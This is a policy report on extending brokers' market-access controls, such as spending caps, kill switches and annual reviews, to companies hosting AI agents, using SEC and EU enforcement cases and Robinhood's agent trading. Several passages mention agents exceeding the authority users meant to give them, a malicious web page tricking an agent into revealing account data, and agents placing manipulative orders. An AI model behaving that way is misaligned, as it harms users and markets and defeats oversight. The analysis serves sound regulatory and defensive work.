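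Someone should know why an agent stopped before restarting it. The European throttle on repeated executions requires a designated member of staff to make every restart, but the host's staff could not handle them all. If the host's software wrongly stopped each agent once a month, staff would have more than 300 false alarms to clear every day. Customers could restart their own agents after a minor stop, using a sign-in that the agent doesn't have. The host's staff would deal with repeated stops and anything that had harmed outsiders.

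After a large stop, the host should restart agents in stages. It could start with 50 agents on reduced limits, watch them for an hour and then add more. If thousands restarted at once, they would all try to catch up on missed work, which could exceed the overall spending cap and trigger another halt. The host should also discard outdated instructions, such as an order for a lunch that has already taken place.

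## Annual reviews, penalties and what enforcement has achieved

Both regimes require firms to check their controls at least once a year, because a control can stop working long before anyone needs it. These checks don't guarantee that the controls will work. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the firm's annual certificate in March 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million that August.

### What a firm has to write down

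Paragraph (e) of the Market Access Rule requires a broker to check regularly that its controls work and to fix any problems promptly. At least once a year, the broker must review its market access business under written procedures and record the result. Its chief executive must then certify that the review took place and that the controls comply with paragraphs (b) and (c). The certificate need not mention paragraph (d), the exclusive control requirement that Wedbush most plainly failed to meet.

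Paragraph (b) also requires a written description of the controls. This description helps inspectors, and the SEC expects the broker's own reviewers to rely on it too. The rule doesn't say how to test a control, but FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes periodic testing as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

Under Article 9 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm's risk management function writes an annual validation report with help from technical staff, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. Internal audit checks the report if the firm has such a function, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies identified. The report covers the firm's own algorithms and trading systems, its approval process, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. Firms reassess their clients each year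 under a separate provision, Article 23.

More people examine the controls under the European system, including some who understand the technology, but the American system makes it easier to identify who vouched for those controls.

Besides the annual review, RTS 6 requires a review before every material change to a firm's live trading systems. Under Article 11, someone chosen by senior management must carry it out, in more depth for bigger changes. This matters because software updates often introduce faults, as Knight's did.

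### How reviews missed the faults

Knight's compliance department began its first assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. This method cannot reveal missing controls. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS, the router that later failed, malfunctioned. They also did not consider that the firm's main risk screen could not block orders.

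The written description was also incomplete. The first narrative, from September 2011, left out Knight's Electronic Trading Group, a large source of its orders. Staff did not add one market-making desk until July 2012, although that desk had sent erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything, and they disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

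Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when its market-making desk kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after trading began on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but the SEC criticized Knight for never considering how it would stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

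The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this drafting mistake as a violation. A similar mistake appeared in a report that eight senior employees had signed for the chief executive. Better wording would not have saved the firm, because the chief executive and all eight employees sincerely believed that Knight complied.

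A reviewer in March who asked how new software reached the router could have found that the obsolete code had been on the servers since 2003, and that the router team had no rule requiring a second person to check an installation. The review could not have found the server that a technician missed in July.

Wedbush's review was much less thorough. On Friday 23 March 2012, a compliance chief asked the firm's two internal auditors to review five areas of the business, and they dated their report the following Monday. One page dealt with high-frequency trading and exchange-traded funds. The SEC found that the auditors had spoken to three employees, read a checklist for new customers and watched the monitoring software in use. The auditors noted that the software had risk settings but did not record testing any of them, and they did not mention the Market Access Rule. They concluded that the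 controls were adequate.

The compliance chief copied this section word for word into a report to the president and the board on 30 March, and the president's certificate is dated the same day. The president also relied on what Jeffrey Bell told him, although Bell had helped write the controls and had a bonus at stake. The auditors would have learned more by asking one customer to try changing a limit than they did from a weekend of paperwork.

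### Goldman Sachs and the one-dollar options

Goldman Sachs had a similar accident on 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's, when it introduced software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. (An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell a security at a set price.) A configuration error turned orders that were not meant to be live into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these to the exchanges in less than an hour, before the market opened. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded.

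Goldman had controls that could have caught this. Its price checks were much looser before the market opened than during the day, and the daytime settings would have stopped thousands of the orders. It also had blocks that automatically shut off outgoing messages when there were too many, but an employee lifted several that morning. The staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the firm's policy on them.

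The SEC also found a failure unrelated to the accident. Goldman calculated its use of its capital limit only once every 30 minutes, left some business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the limit. Knight had lacked the same kind of automatic stop, and its loss had been public for a year.

Goldman lost $38 million. It could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades as clearly erroneous, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). So the exchanges' rules, not Goldman's controls, reduced the potential loss by about $462 million. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

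### The enforcement record

The table gives one case for each of eight firms. These are prominent cases, not every action that regulators have taken.

| Year | Firm | Regulator | Whose orders | Control that failed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Knight Capital | SEC | Customers' orders, which the firm's router multiplied | Capital limit with no power to block orders | $12 million |
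| 2014 | Wedbush | SEC | Customers' | Limits that customers could change | $2.44 million |
| 2014 | Morgan Stanley | SEC | A customer's | Credit limit that staff raised to fit the orders | $4 million |
| 2015 | Goldman Sachs | SEC | Its own | Loose price checks and lifted message blocks | $7 million |
| 2016 | Merrill Lynch | SEC and exchanges | Its own and customers' | Size limits too high to matter | $15.5 million |
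| 2016 | Wilson-Davis | SEC | Its own | Inadequate controls and certificate | $75,000 from two executives |
| 2019 | Lek Securities | SEC | A customer's | Manipulation control that the firm loosened | $1 million, plus $420,000 from its founder |
| 2024 | Citigroup's London broker | FCA and PRA | Its own | No hard limit on a whole basket | £61.7 million |

Only three of the eight cases, those against Wedbush, Morgan Stanley and Lek Securities, were mainly about a broker's failure to restrain a customer. Knight and Merrill Lynch were handling customers' orders in some or all of the incidents, but the brokers themselves made the mistakes.

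The three customer cases involved fraud, suspected manipulation or anonymous traders. The regulator did not trace any of them to a customer's malfunctioning algorithm, the danger the SEC had used to illustrate the need for the rule. Brokers' limits may now stop such algorithms early, or the resulting losses may be too small to prompt a case. Either way, these cases are better evidence about dishonest customers and careless brokers than about runaway customer programs, though anyone hosting AI agents has to worry about all of these problems.

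European cases are scarcer. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an academic interview study, notes that the UK is one of the few European countries where regulators or trading venues are known to have intervened over weak algorithmic controls. For example, the futures exchange ICE Futures Europe disciplined the trading firm Allston Capital for failing to stop its employees from using algorithms to trade in a disorderly way. Other interventions don't appear in tables of fines. In one, the FCA's surveillance unit raised concerns with a firm, which then changed its algorithm and its controls.

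### Penalties and the money at stake

Knight's penalty was about 2.6% of its loss. Goldman's was about 18% of its loss, or 1.4% of what it might have lost. Citigroup's London broker is the exception, since its fines exceeded the $48 million that the error cost it.

When a firm trades for itself, it may not matter much that a penalty is small, because the trading loss is already a punishment. Knight's loss left it short of capital, and its parent had merged with another trading company, GETCO, by the time the SEC settled the case. Knight and other firms probably learned little more from the $12 million penalty.

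The customer cases are different because a broker can collect fees while someone else suffers the harm. Lek Securities earned commissions from Avalon in this way, and Morgan Stanley's failure contributed to its customer's collapse, not to any trading loss of its own. For such brokers, the penalty and legal costs may be the main loss from a failure. Deterrence would therefore call for larger penalties in these cases than in those where firms lost their own money, but the penalties of $1 million, $2.44 million and $4 million were the smallest in the table.

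FINRA alleged that Wedbush "made millions of dollars" from market access, which is too vague to compare with the firm's penalty. The penalty can be roughly compared with trading volume instead. The SEC put that volume at 30 billion shares a month when it brought the charges and at 10 billion in the settled order. For about 18 months of trading, the penalty came to roughly $4.50 per million shares using the first figure, or $14 using the second.

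After that penalty, FINRA and two exchanges fined Wedbush another $1.8 million in 2015 for similar failures. It paid one of those exchanges $1 million in 2019 because its controls were still too weak to detect possible manipulation. Wedbush had stopped offering market access in June 2015, partly because of the regulators' actions, so enforcement did help close a risky business, though it took several years and more than one case.

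Besides paying fines, Knight and Wedbush each had to hire an independent consultant to examine their controls, and the SEC staff could object to the choice of consultant. The consultant had to send the report to the firm and the SEC staff at the same time, so the firm could not soften it first. A firm that disliked a recommendation could propose an alternative, but the consultant decided whether it was good enough. Neither firm had managed to review its own controls this thoroughly, and the consultant's review may have been more useful than the fine.

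### When individuals paid

The SEC (2014) announced that Bell and his colleague Christina Fillhart had agreed to pay just over $85,000 between them. That was about a fifth of the $415,000 in bonuses they had received during the period. The SEC did not charge the president who signed Wedbush's inaccurate certificate. Investment Executive reported that FINRA, in its own complaint, made the more troubling allegation that Wedbush had paid some compliance staff according to how much its customers traded.

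The SEC first charged a chief executive over the certificate itself in December 2016. Paul Davis ran Wilson-Davis, a small Utah broker that traded with its own money. He had signed the certificate without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, or making reasonable inquiries about the annual review. He settled for $25,000 (SEC, 2016).

The firm's head trader paid a $50,000 penalty and gave up about $77,000 in profits and interest. A former trader paid about $600,000 in all, most of it profits from improper short sales. The firm contested the charges at first, but a later order listed in the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-17733* imposed sanctions on it too.

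Samuel Lek's penalty was far larger than Davis's, and he also agreed to be barred from the industry. In the Knight and Goldman settlements, the SEC charged only the firms. A chief executive who signs in good faith after a poor review seems to run little personal risk, while one who signs without asking anything runs some. Executives therefore have a reason to ask for a review, but perhaps little reason to make sure it is thorough.

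### What practitioners say about the European rules

Penalties can't show how many accidents the rules prevented, because a blocked order harms no one and usually leads to no case. Eight cases are also almost no evidence of how the hundreds of other brokers behave. An increase in cases might come from worse controls or just from more active inspectors. FINRA still finds the Market Access Rule worth its attention and gave it its own section in the December 2025 oversight report (FINRA, 2025).

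*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on 2021 interviews with 19 people, including 13 senior staff at investment firms and three regulators. Most interviewees understood RTS 6 well, supported its aims and thought their firms had made a real effort to comply. None could recall an incident caused by a firm's failure to check an algorithm properly before using it.

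They were more doubtful about the people doing the checking. One senior manager thought very few people besides the traders and developers could explain in basic terms what each algorithm did. A compliance officer said that colleagues without a trading background would depend on what the programmer told them, which is hardly an independent check. One firm had hired consultants a month before the rules began and asked for the minimum. Another had slowed some of its algorithms to avoid the stricter requirements.

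Some of the answers are directly relevant to brokers. One manager's firm had no kill switch because it didn't trade on its own account, even though customers' orders can also go wrong. Others said they could examine clients' algorithms only to a limited extent, because clients guard their code and there is too much of it to read. These limits support the decision in both regimes to control the orders instead.

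The interviewees said little about price collars and other pre-trade limits. The study suggests that these limits may be uncontroversial, or that firms may set them so loosely that nobody notices them. Merrill Lynch's limits appear to fit the second explanation.

The annual self-assessment drew few complaints, but this is only partly reassuring. One regulator thought it no more burdensome than other rules. When ESMA consulted the industry, many firms said that a lack of guidance had led to reports that varied in content and were of doubtful use to regulators. They still opposed a standard template because they feared it would turn the self-assessment into a box-ticking exercise.

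The author found the interviewees through professional contacts, and some invitees declined, so the sample may favour confident firms. The study also leaves out the chapter of RTS 6 on client access. It can show where controls might be weak, but not whether the rules reduced accidents. To measure that, one could compare how often brokers, especially those that had offered naked access, asked exchanges to cancel erroneous trades before and after a rule took effect. A fall in these requests might still have other causes, such as better software or calmer markets.

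### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Penalties have a more basic weakness if a firm can do more damage than it could ever pay for. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) argues that this is now normal in automated trading. Its opening example is Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' house, whom US prosecutors accused of helping to cause the May 2010 crash, which briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value. Yadav acknowledges that many people doubt he could have caused it alone, but a trader like him could never pay a fine close to that amount.

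Securities law punishes people mainly for intending to deceive, failing to take reasonable care, or breaking a rule that applies regardless of fault. Each type of liability is supposed to make traders weigh the punishment against the gains from misbehaving. Yadav gives two reasons why this works badly for algorithms.

Some error is unavoidable because programmers have to write instructions before they know what the market will do. They can keep an algorithm simple and predictable, but then it won't earn much, or they can make it sophisticated and accept that it will sometimes respond wrongly to events. The threat of punishment cannot prevent errors that nobody knows how to avoid.

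Errors also spread between firms. Algorithms at other firms react to a wrong price within fractions of a second, and many of them are programmed similarly. A firm that took reasonable care, and so was not negligent, may therefore still set off enormous losses elsewhere. A stricter rule could hold the firm liable anyway, but the firm would still lack the money to cover those losses.

Mandatory controls address part of this argument. A hard limit takes effect before the damage occurs, and it works just as well for a firm with no money. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to its router, its ability to afford a $460 million loss would not have mattered.

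Regulators enforce the duty to have controls mainly through penalties, so a firm that expects that a disaster would bankrupt it anyway has a weaker reason to spend money on controls. Inspections before anything goes wrong are therefore important. The American requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" also resembles the reasonable-care standard that Yadav finds inadequate.

Contagion is the bigger gap, because a broker's credit limits cap only what its customers can do through that broker, not what many firms' algorithms do together. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, limits on each agent reduced the fall after a false headline but did not prevent it. Controls of this kind make individual disasters smaller without making the whole market safe, and Yadav's own proposals include separate measures to contain contagion.

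### What a regulator of the example host would need

To check whether the example host controls its 10,000 agents, a regulator would first need an accurate list of every route by which an agent can act, including the payment system, the mail server and the file store. For each route, the host should name the control that can block an action there. This list would be a better starting point than a signed certificate, since Knight's and Wedbush's certificates were unreliable. The regulator would learn more from finding a route with no control than from reading a page of controls that work as intended.

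It would also need the current limits and the host's record of changes to them. Wedbush kept no such record. It also failed to keep some customers' trading instructions, so its staff could not tell which of those customers' orders were of a type they weren't allowed to send. The host should keep records of its agents' actions, including the ones it refused, where neither the agents nor the customers can alter them.

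An inspector could not read all of these. If each agent takes 20 actions a day, the host has 200,000 to account for daily. Sampling helps with common faults. If one action in 1,000 breaks a limit, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one in a million does, the chance is about 0.3%, so the sample would probably miss a rare violation that could be serious, such as the email with the patient list.

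For rare faults, the regulator should test the controls directly. It could open an ordinary customer account, connect its own agent, and try to spend $600 under a $500 cap, raise the cap from the settings page, or return under a new name after a ban. It could also ask the host, without warning, to stop 50 test agents, and time how long the host takes to stop them. These tests would show whether the limits exist and work, and they need no access to the code of customers' agents.

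The host is harder to inspect than a broker because an agent's emails may contain medical or legal secrets, while an order for 300 shares reveals little about anyone. The regulator could usually start with times, recipients, amounts and the host's decisions, and ask for the contents of messages only when it had a specific reason.

The regulator would also want evidence that doesn't come from the host. Exchanges see every order a broker sends them, and they raised the alarm in both the Wedbush and Lek Securities cases. Nobody sees as much of what a host's agents do, because each shop or mail provider sees only its own part. These outsiders would need a way to report an agent to the regulator, and the agent's actions would need a label identifying its host.

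Finally, the host should have to report both accidents and near misses, such as a faulty update that its spending cap stopped after ten seconds. Hosts will be reluctant to do this if every report leads to a fine, so the regulator might promise leniency for faults that a host finds, reports and fixes. The regulator should then ask whether the fix covers other systems where the same problem could occur. Knight failed to ask this after its own test data caused a $7.5 million loss.

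## Brokers whose customers trade through AI agents

Some US brokers already let customers' AI agents trade in live accounts. The Market Access Rule covers the orders these agents send to exchanges, although the SEC wrote it in 2010 with simpler programs in mind. These brokers' services are therefore the closest test so far of whether a broker can take responsibility for an AI agent that it did not build and may know almost nothing about.

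### How a customer connects an agent

Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. Customers connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' software. A customer gives the agent the web address of Robinhood's server and signs in to authorise the connection. Robinhood then prompts the customer to open a separate account for the agent. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has instructions for several AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Grok, but other products that support MCP can also connect.

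The agent can then call a set of tools on Robinhood's server. Suppose a customer tells it to buy $100 of Ford shares whenever the price falls 2% in a day. The agent can use one tool to look up the price, another to check the available cash and a third to place the order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* also lists tools for cancelling orders and for simulating them. A simulation returns any warnings before the agent places the order. At launch, agents could trade only shares and could not sell short.

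The agent can trade only with the money in its own account, but it can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. If a customer gives an agent $500 and keeps $80,000 in other Robinhood accounts, the agent can't lose the $80,000 by trading, but a malicious web page could trick it into revealing information about those accounts.

Customers can review an order before the agent places it, or let the agent trade without asking. At first, this seems to have depended on what the customer told the agent to do. Finder reports that Robinhood had already turned approvals on by default for the agents it offers when it was still introducing its own approval setting for outside agents. Until customers have that setting, they may only be able to tell the agent to ask for approval, an instruction it could misread.

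Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and shows the agent's activity in its app, where the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that it planned to add options, cryptocurrency, event contracts and futures. The Market Access Rule covers only securities, so other rules would govern agents' trades in some of these products. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents through MCP.

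### Robinhood's own agents

By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, which were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Robinhood (2026) counts every use of a tool, and many were probably price checks, although Roberts describes them as transactions.

On 29 September Robinhood announced its own agents, which customers can set up inside its app without connecting anything. In a demonstration Roberts saw, the customer chose among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and the agent asks them to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning.

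In May, Robinhood let customers use agents they had found elsewhere. It now selects the models, supplies the tools and charges for usage. In its *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent before its release, Robinhood acknowledges that it operates the platform around the model and logs the agent's prompts, output and actions. The customer terms may differ, but a company that keeps such logs can hardly claim to be uninvolved in what the agent does.

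Robinhood's page advertising the new agents, *Put institutional power to work*, still includes the disclaimer from May that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The disclaimer refers to third-party agents, but the page also promotes Robinhood's own, and a customer could easily think the disclaimer covers those too.

### Robinhood's case for leaving responsibility with customers

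Robinhood says that customers make all the investment decisions and assume all the risk, even when an agent places the orders. There is a good argument for this in the case of outside agents. The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides how much money it gets. The model runs on another company's computers, and its developer can change it without telling the broker. Brokers don't audit the newsletters or spreadsheets that customers base their orders on, and the Market Access Rule doesn't require them to read a hedge fund's code.

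An official connection may also be safer than the password sharing it replaces. An agent that logs in to the ordinary website with a customer's password could reach all the customer's money, and the broker might not realise that software was trading. The separate account limits the money at risk and shows the broker which orders come from agents. If brokers were responsible for every poor decision an agent made, some would close the connection, and their customers might go back to sharing passwords.

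Roberts reports that Robinhood also compares an agent's suggestions to advice from a friend or the internet, so it does not regard hosting agents as giving financial advice. The comparison is weaker for Robinhood's own agents, because Robinhood chooses them and charges for them, and they place orders, which a friend doesn't usually do.

### The House Democrats' case

Seven House Democrats sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about these services on 23 June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They didn't name a broker, but the disclaimers they described closely match Robinhood's. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's duties, and what liability AI developers had.

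The members' main worry was that only the customer would be responsible. AI developers mostly operate outside securities regulation, and the brokers' disclaimers put the risk on customers. A hedge fund that connects an algorithm to the market probably employs someone who understands it, but a person with $2,000 and a chatbot may be unable to tell whether the model has old information, favours certain products or fails to account for their need for the money next month. The members argued that people who use a registered broker reasonably expect more protection than this.

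They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits. Since 2011, the Market Access Rule, which the letter does not mention, has required brokers with market access to check the size of orders. Other questions are harder to answer, including when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

The members asked for replies by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), had found no public response by 13 August. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules in a speech in May, before Robinhood's launch, though he thought it could spread errors and misconduct faster than before. He also listed how broker definitions apply to trading software as a possible subject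 for new rules.

Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, praised the SEC for letting electronic trading systems register as brokers instead of as full exchanges in the late 1990s. The operators of these systems still had to control orders later, because the Market Access Rule covers them too. The SEC could likewise be flexible about how AI developers register while requiring somebody to check the orders.

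### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a single question. A broker can have a duty to check an agent's orders without having to repay the customer's losses, and who is guilty if the agent manipulates a price is a separate question.

| Question | What mainly decides it | Position for a US customer's outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must run controls on the orders? | The Market Access Rule | The broker with market access |
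| Who bears the customer's trading loss? | The customer's agreement with the broker | Usually the customer, unless the broker broke a duty to that customer |
| Who answers for manipulation that nobody intended? | Laws on fraud and manipulation | Unsettled for the customer and developer; the broker can still face penalties for weak controls |

### The checks an agent's order needs

The Market Access Rule applies to orders whether a person or a program produced them, so an AI agent's order needs the same checks as any other. The check for duplicate orders could be especially useful. If an agent orders $200 of Ford shares and loses its connection before receiving confirmation, it may assume the order failed and send another. A person might make the same mistake once or twice, but a badly written agent could keep sending orders until the account ran out of money.

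The separate account makes the credit check fairly easy when the agent cannot borrow. If the broker deducts each order from the available cash, an agent with $500 cannot run up a $5,000 bill. But this protects the broker better than the customer, because the agent can still lose most of the $500 on trades it can afford. It can also buy and sell the same shares all day, losing a little each time.

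Robinhood's advertised safeguards are mostly tools for the customer, and they can't replace the broker's controls. Customers can raise their own limits or turn off approvals, but the Market Access Rule requires the broker to keep "direct and exclusive control" of its checks. Warnings from simulated orders go to the agent, which may ignore them. This doesn't suggest that Robinhood lacks the required filters, since brokers seldom advertise them and orders from its ordinary customers need them too.

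The disclaimer is therefore compatible with the rule if it describes only the agents, because a broker need not supervise how a customer's agent reasons. It would conflict with the rule if it meant that the broker didn't monitor the agent's orders. Customers could not release the broker from its duty to monitor orders by accepting its terms, because section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules.

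The customer's disconnect button also does less than a broker must be able to do. Under the terms for employee testers, disabling the agent stops new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. If customers' terms are the same, customers who disconnect an agent must still check for pending orders. Robinhood could make the button safer by offering to cancel those orders at the same time.

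### The firm that has to run the checks

An order from a Robinhood customer can pass through several firms. Robinhood Financial provides the brokerage service, and a sister company, Robinhood Securities, clears the trades. Both are registered brokers. Robinhood's disclosures don't specify which one has access to exchanges, but they state that Robinhood Securities routes and executes orders for UK customers, so it is more likely than Robinhood Financial to have the duty under the Market Access Rule.

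Retail brokers also send many orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves or pass them on. Knight Capital was one. The duty depends on the route each order takes.

| Route of the order | Firm that must run the Market Access Rule checks |
|---|---|
| Robinhood Securities sends it to an exchange under its own identifier | Robinhood Securities |
| Robinhood passes it to a wholesaler, which sends it to an exchange | The wholesaler |
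| A wholesaler fills it from its own shares | Probably none, because the order never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system |

Brokers still have some responsibility in the case described in the last row. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every member firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, and a broker that invites agents onto its platform has made them part of its business. But Rule 3110 is more general and doesn't list the checks that each order must pass.

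In the middle row, the wholesaler must run the checks but may know only that the order came from Robinhood, not which customer sent it or whether an agent was involved. The wholesaler's credit limit for Robinhood as a whole might be hundreds of millions of dollars, so the wholesaler would not notice an agent emptying a $2,000 account. It could hand some regulatory checks to Robinhood under the exception for registered brokers, but not the credit and error checks.

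Robinhood is better placed to protect individual customers because it can see the separate account and often the agent's previous orders. It would make sense for Robinhood to check each order first, even where the legal duty belongs to the wholesaler, and to mark agents' orders before passing them on, although the Market Access Rule requires neither.

### The customer's losses

Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell half of a holding if the price drops 5%, and the agent sells all of it. The order is small, the price is normal and the customer owns the shares, so it passes every check. If the price then recovers, the customer has lost money because the agent misunderstood an instruction. Robinhood's terms put this loss on the customer, and the Market Access Rule doesn't change that.

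The rule doesn't guarantee compensation when a broker's control fails. The SEC can penalise the broker, as it penalised Morgan Stanley after Rochdale Securities collapsed, but Rochdale bore its own losses. A Robinhood customer who blamed a loss on a missing filter would probably have to bring a claim in arbitration and show that the missing filter caused the loss.

Customers might have a better claim if the broker had recommended the trade. Under Regulation Best Interest, a US broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. Robinhood probably isn't recommending a trade when an outside agent chooses it independently. A regulator seems more likely to object when Robinhood's own agent proposes a stock using tools and data Robinhood selected. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think the SEC may have to decide case by case whether such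 services give investment advice, and whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the software.

The evidence in a dispute will depend on records of what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Robinhood said at the May launch that its support team could review both. This is useful, but it seems hard to reconcile with a statement that the company doesn't monitor agents. Robinhood may mean that it looks only after a complaint. If so, it should tell customers how much of a conversation with an outside agent it can see.

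### Manipulation that nobody intended

An agent might place and cancel orders in the same pattern as Avalon's traders, who never meant the orders they cancelled to be filled. The agent's owner may have asked only for a profit, and the agent might have cancelled because it read a news story or because it had learned that the pattern tended to make money.

The Husch Blackwell lawyers explain that this is difficult under US law because many fraud and manipulation offences require scienter, broadly an intention to deceive or, in some cases, recklessness. For futures, the law defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. The lawyers note that regulators have held firms responsible for their algorithms before, but it's unclear how those cases apply to an agent that develops its own method.

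Robinhood's terms for employee testers make the user responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". This may decide whether Robinhood or the user pays, but a private contract cannot satisfy a legal requirement of intent if the user had none.

European law depends less on intent, because the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator there could act on what the orders did, although it might still consider the owner's state of mind when setting a penalty.

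The broker's duty avoids some of this difficulty. A broker can block a suspicious pattern without deciding what anyone intended, which is how the filter against self-trading in Nandi and colleagues' simulation worked. A regulator can also penalise the broker for inadequate controls even if the customer is innocent.

A broker's warning could also strengthen a regulator's later argument that a customer had been reckless, for example if Robinhood told the customer that their agent had repeatedly placed and cancelled large orders, and the customer left it running. Warnings would help less if customers received so many that they stopped reading them.

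### Guidance from FINRA, ESMA and the FCA

Regulators have written more about firms' own agents than about agents used by the firms' customers. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can trace a decision. It suggests that firms track what agents do, limit their actions and decide where a person should be involved. These suggestions would also suit customers' agents, but FINRA addresses them to firms that develop or use agents themselves.

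Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes what FINRA had heard from its members by January 2026. It lists agents that firms were beginning to explore, including some that devise and execute trading strategies. The post added no new requirements and appeared four months before Robinhood let customers use their own agents.

ESMA goes further in a February 2026 briefing that is not specifically about retail customers. It considers an order algorithmic if a computer set its price, quantity or timing, even if a person approved it afterwards. A trade is therefore algorithmic if an agent proposes 40 shares at €25 and the customer clicks "approve", but not if the agent only points out that a company looks cheap and the customer fills in the order. Under this reading, Robinhood's default approvals would not exempt its agents' orders from the European rules.

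It is less clear which of those rules would apply to a European broker with a similar service. A firm that gives direct electronic access must ensure that its clients comply with the rules, and ESMA says the firm is solely responsible for this if the client is not a regulated investment firm. But under EU Regulation 2017/565, clients don't count as having direct electronic access if they can't choose the exact fraction of a second at which their orders enter the market. This probably excludes most people who use an agent through a retail app.

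ESMA's briefing could lead to the same result. When one market participant's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. ESMA seems to have had businesses in mind, since its example is an algorithm supplied by a company outside the EU. If the same reasoning covered retail customers, their brokers might have to test agents they cannot see. RTS 6 does not require this even of brokers that give hedge funds direct access.

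The briefing's discussion of AI is mostly about firms' own systems. ESMA recommends that firms include AI in their annual self-assessments and expects them to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. This problem is even greater with customers' agents, because a developer may update the model without the customer or the broker knowing. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI, so it doesn't make up for the briefing's limited coverage of customers' agents.

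In the UK, the FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls covered firms that trade with their own money, so it offers little guidance on customers' agents. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, discussing agents that act for the public, doubted that a person could approve everything the agents do.

### Many customers and a few models

Checks on each customer can miss a problem that appears only when many agents act together. Suppose 30,000 agents each try to buy $1,000 of the same small company's shares one morning. Their orders total $30 million, in a stock that might normally trade $2 million a day. Every customer has the money, every order is small and none is a duplicate. A price collar might block the later orders, but only after the earlier ones had driven up the price.

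The House Democrats raised this possibility, known as herding, and asked whether the SEC had studied it. Agents might herd because they use the same model, read the same data or act at the same time. Robinhood's service could encourage all three. It offered GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model. It sells subscriptions to shared data, including a service that looks for stocks attracting attention on social media. If thousands of customers set a Loop to check the market "every morning", many will probably choose the moment it opens.

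People also herd without AI agents, as in January 2021, when small investors, many of them Robinhood customers, drove up the price of GameStop. Agents with different instructions might disagree more than people who read the same online forum. Also, 150,000 small accounts hold far less money than the market for a company like Apple, so the danger for now is mainly in thinly traded shares. Wang and Saxena's crashes occurred in a simulated market for such shares.

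A broker could reduce the risk by adding up its agents' orders in each stock and slowing them when the total became unusual, though a customer whose sell order is delayed may get a worse price. The broker could also start scheduled tasks at slightly different times, but in Wang and Saxena's simulation this did little once there were enough agents.

No single company can easily see whether AI agents are herding. Robinhood knows which model each of its own agents uses, but it may not know which model an outside agent uses, and it can't see orders at eToro or Public. An exchange sees orders from many brokers but doesn't know which ones came from agents. An AI developer may notice thousands of customers asking about the same stock but not know which of them bought it. To measure herding, a regulator would need brokers to label agents' orders and record the model when they know it.

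## Giving the same duty to other companies that host AI agents

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to check a customer's order before it reaches an exchange, even if an AI agent placed the order for $100 of Ford shares, but no comparable rule requires any company to check the same agent's purchase of $100 of printer paper. A legislature that wanted to extend the broker's duty to such purchases would have to choose which company should have it, because several companies usually contribute to each of an agent's actions.

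### Which company is most like a broker

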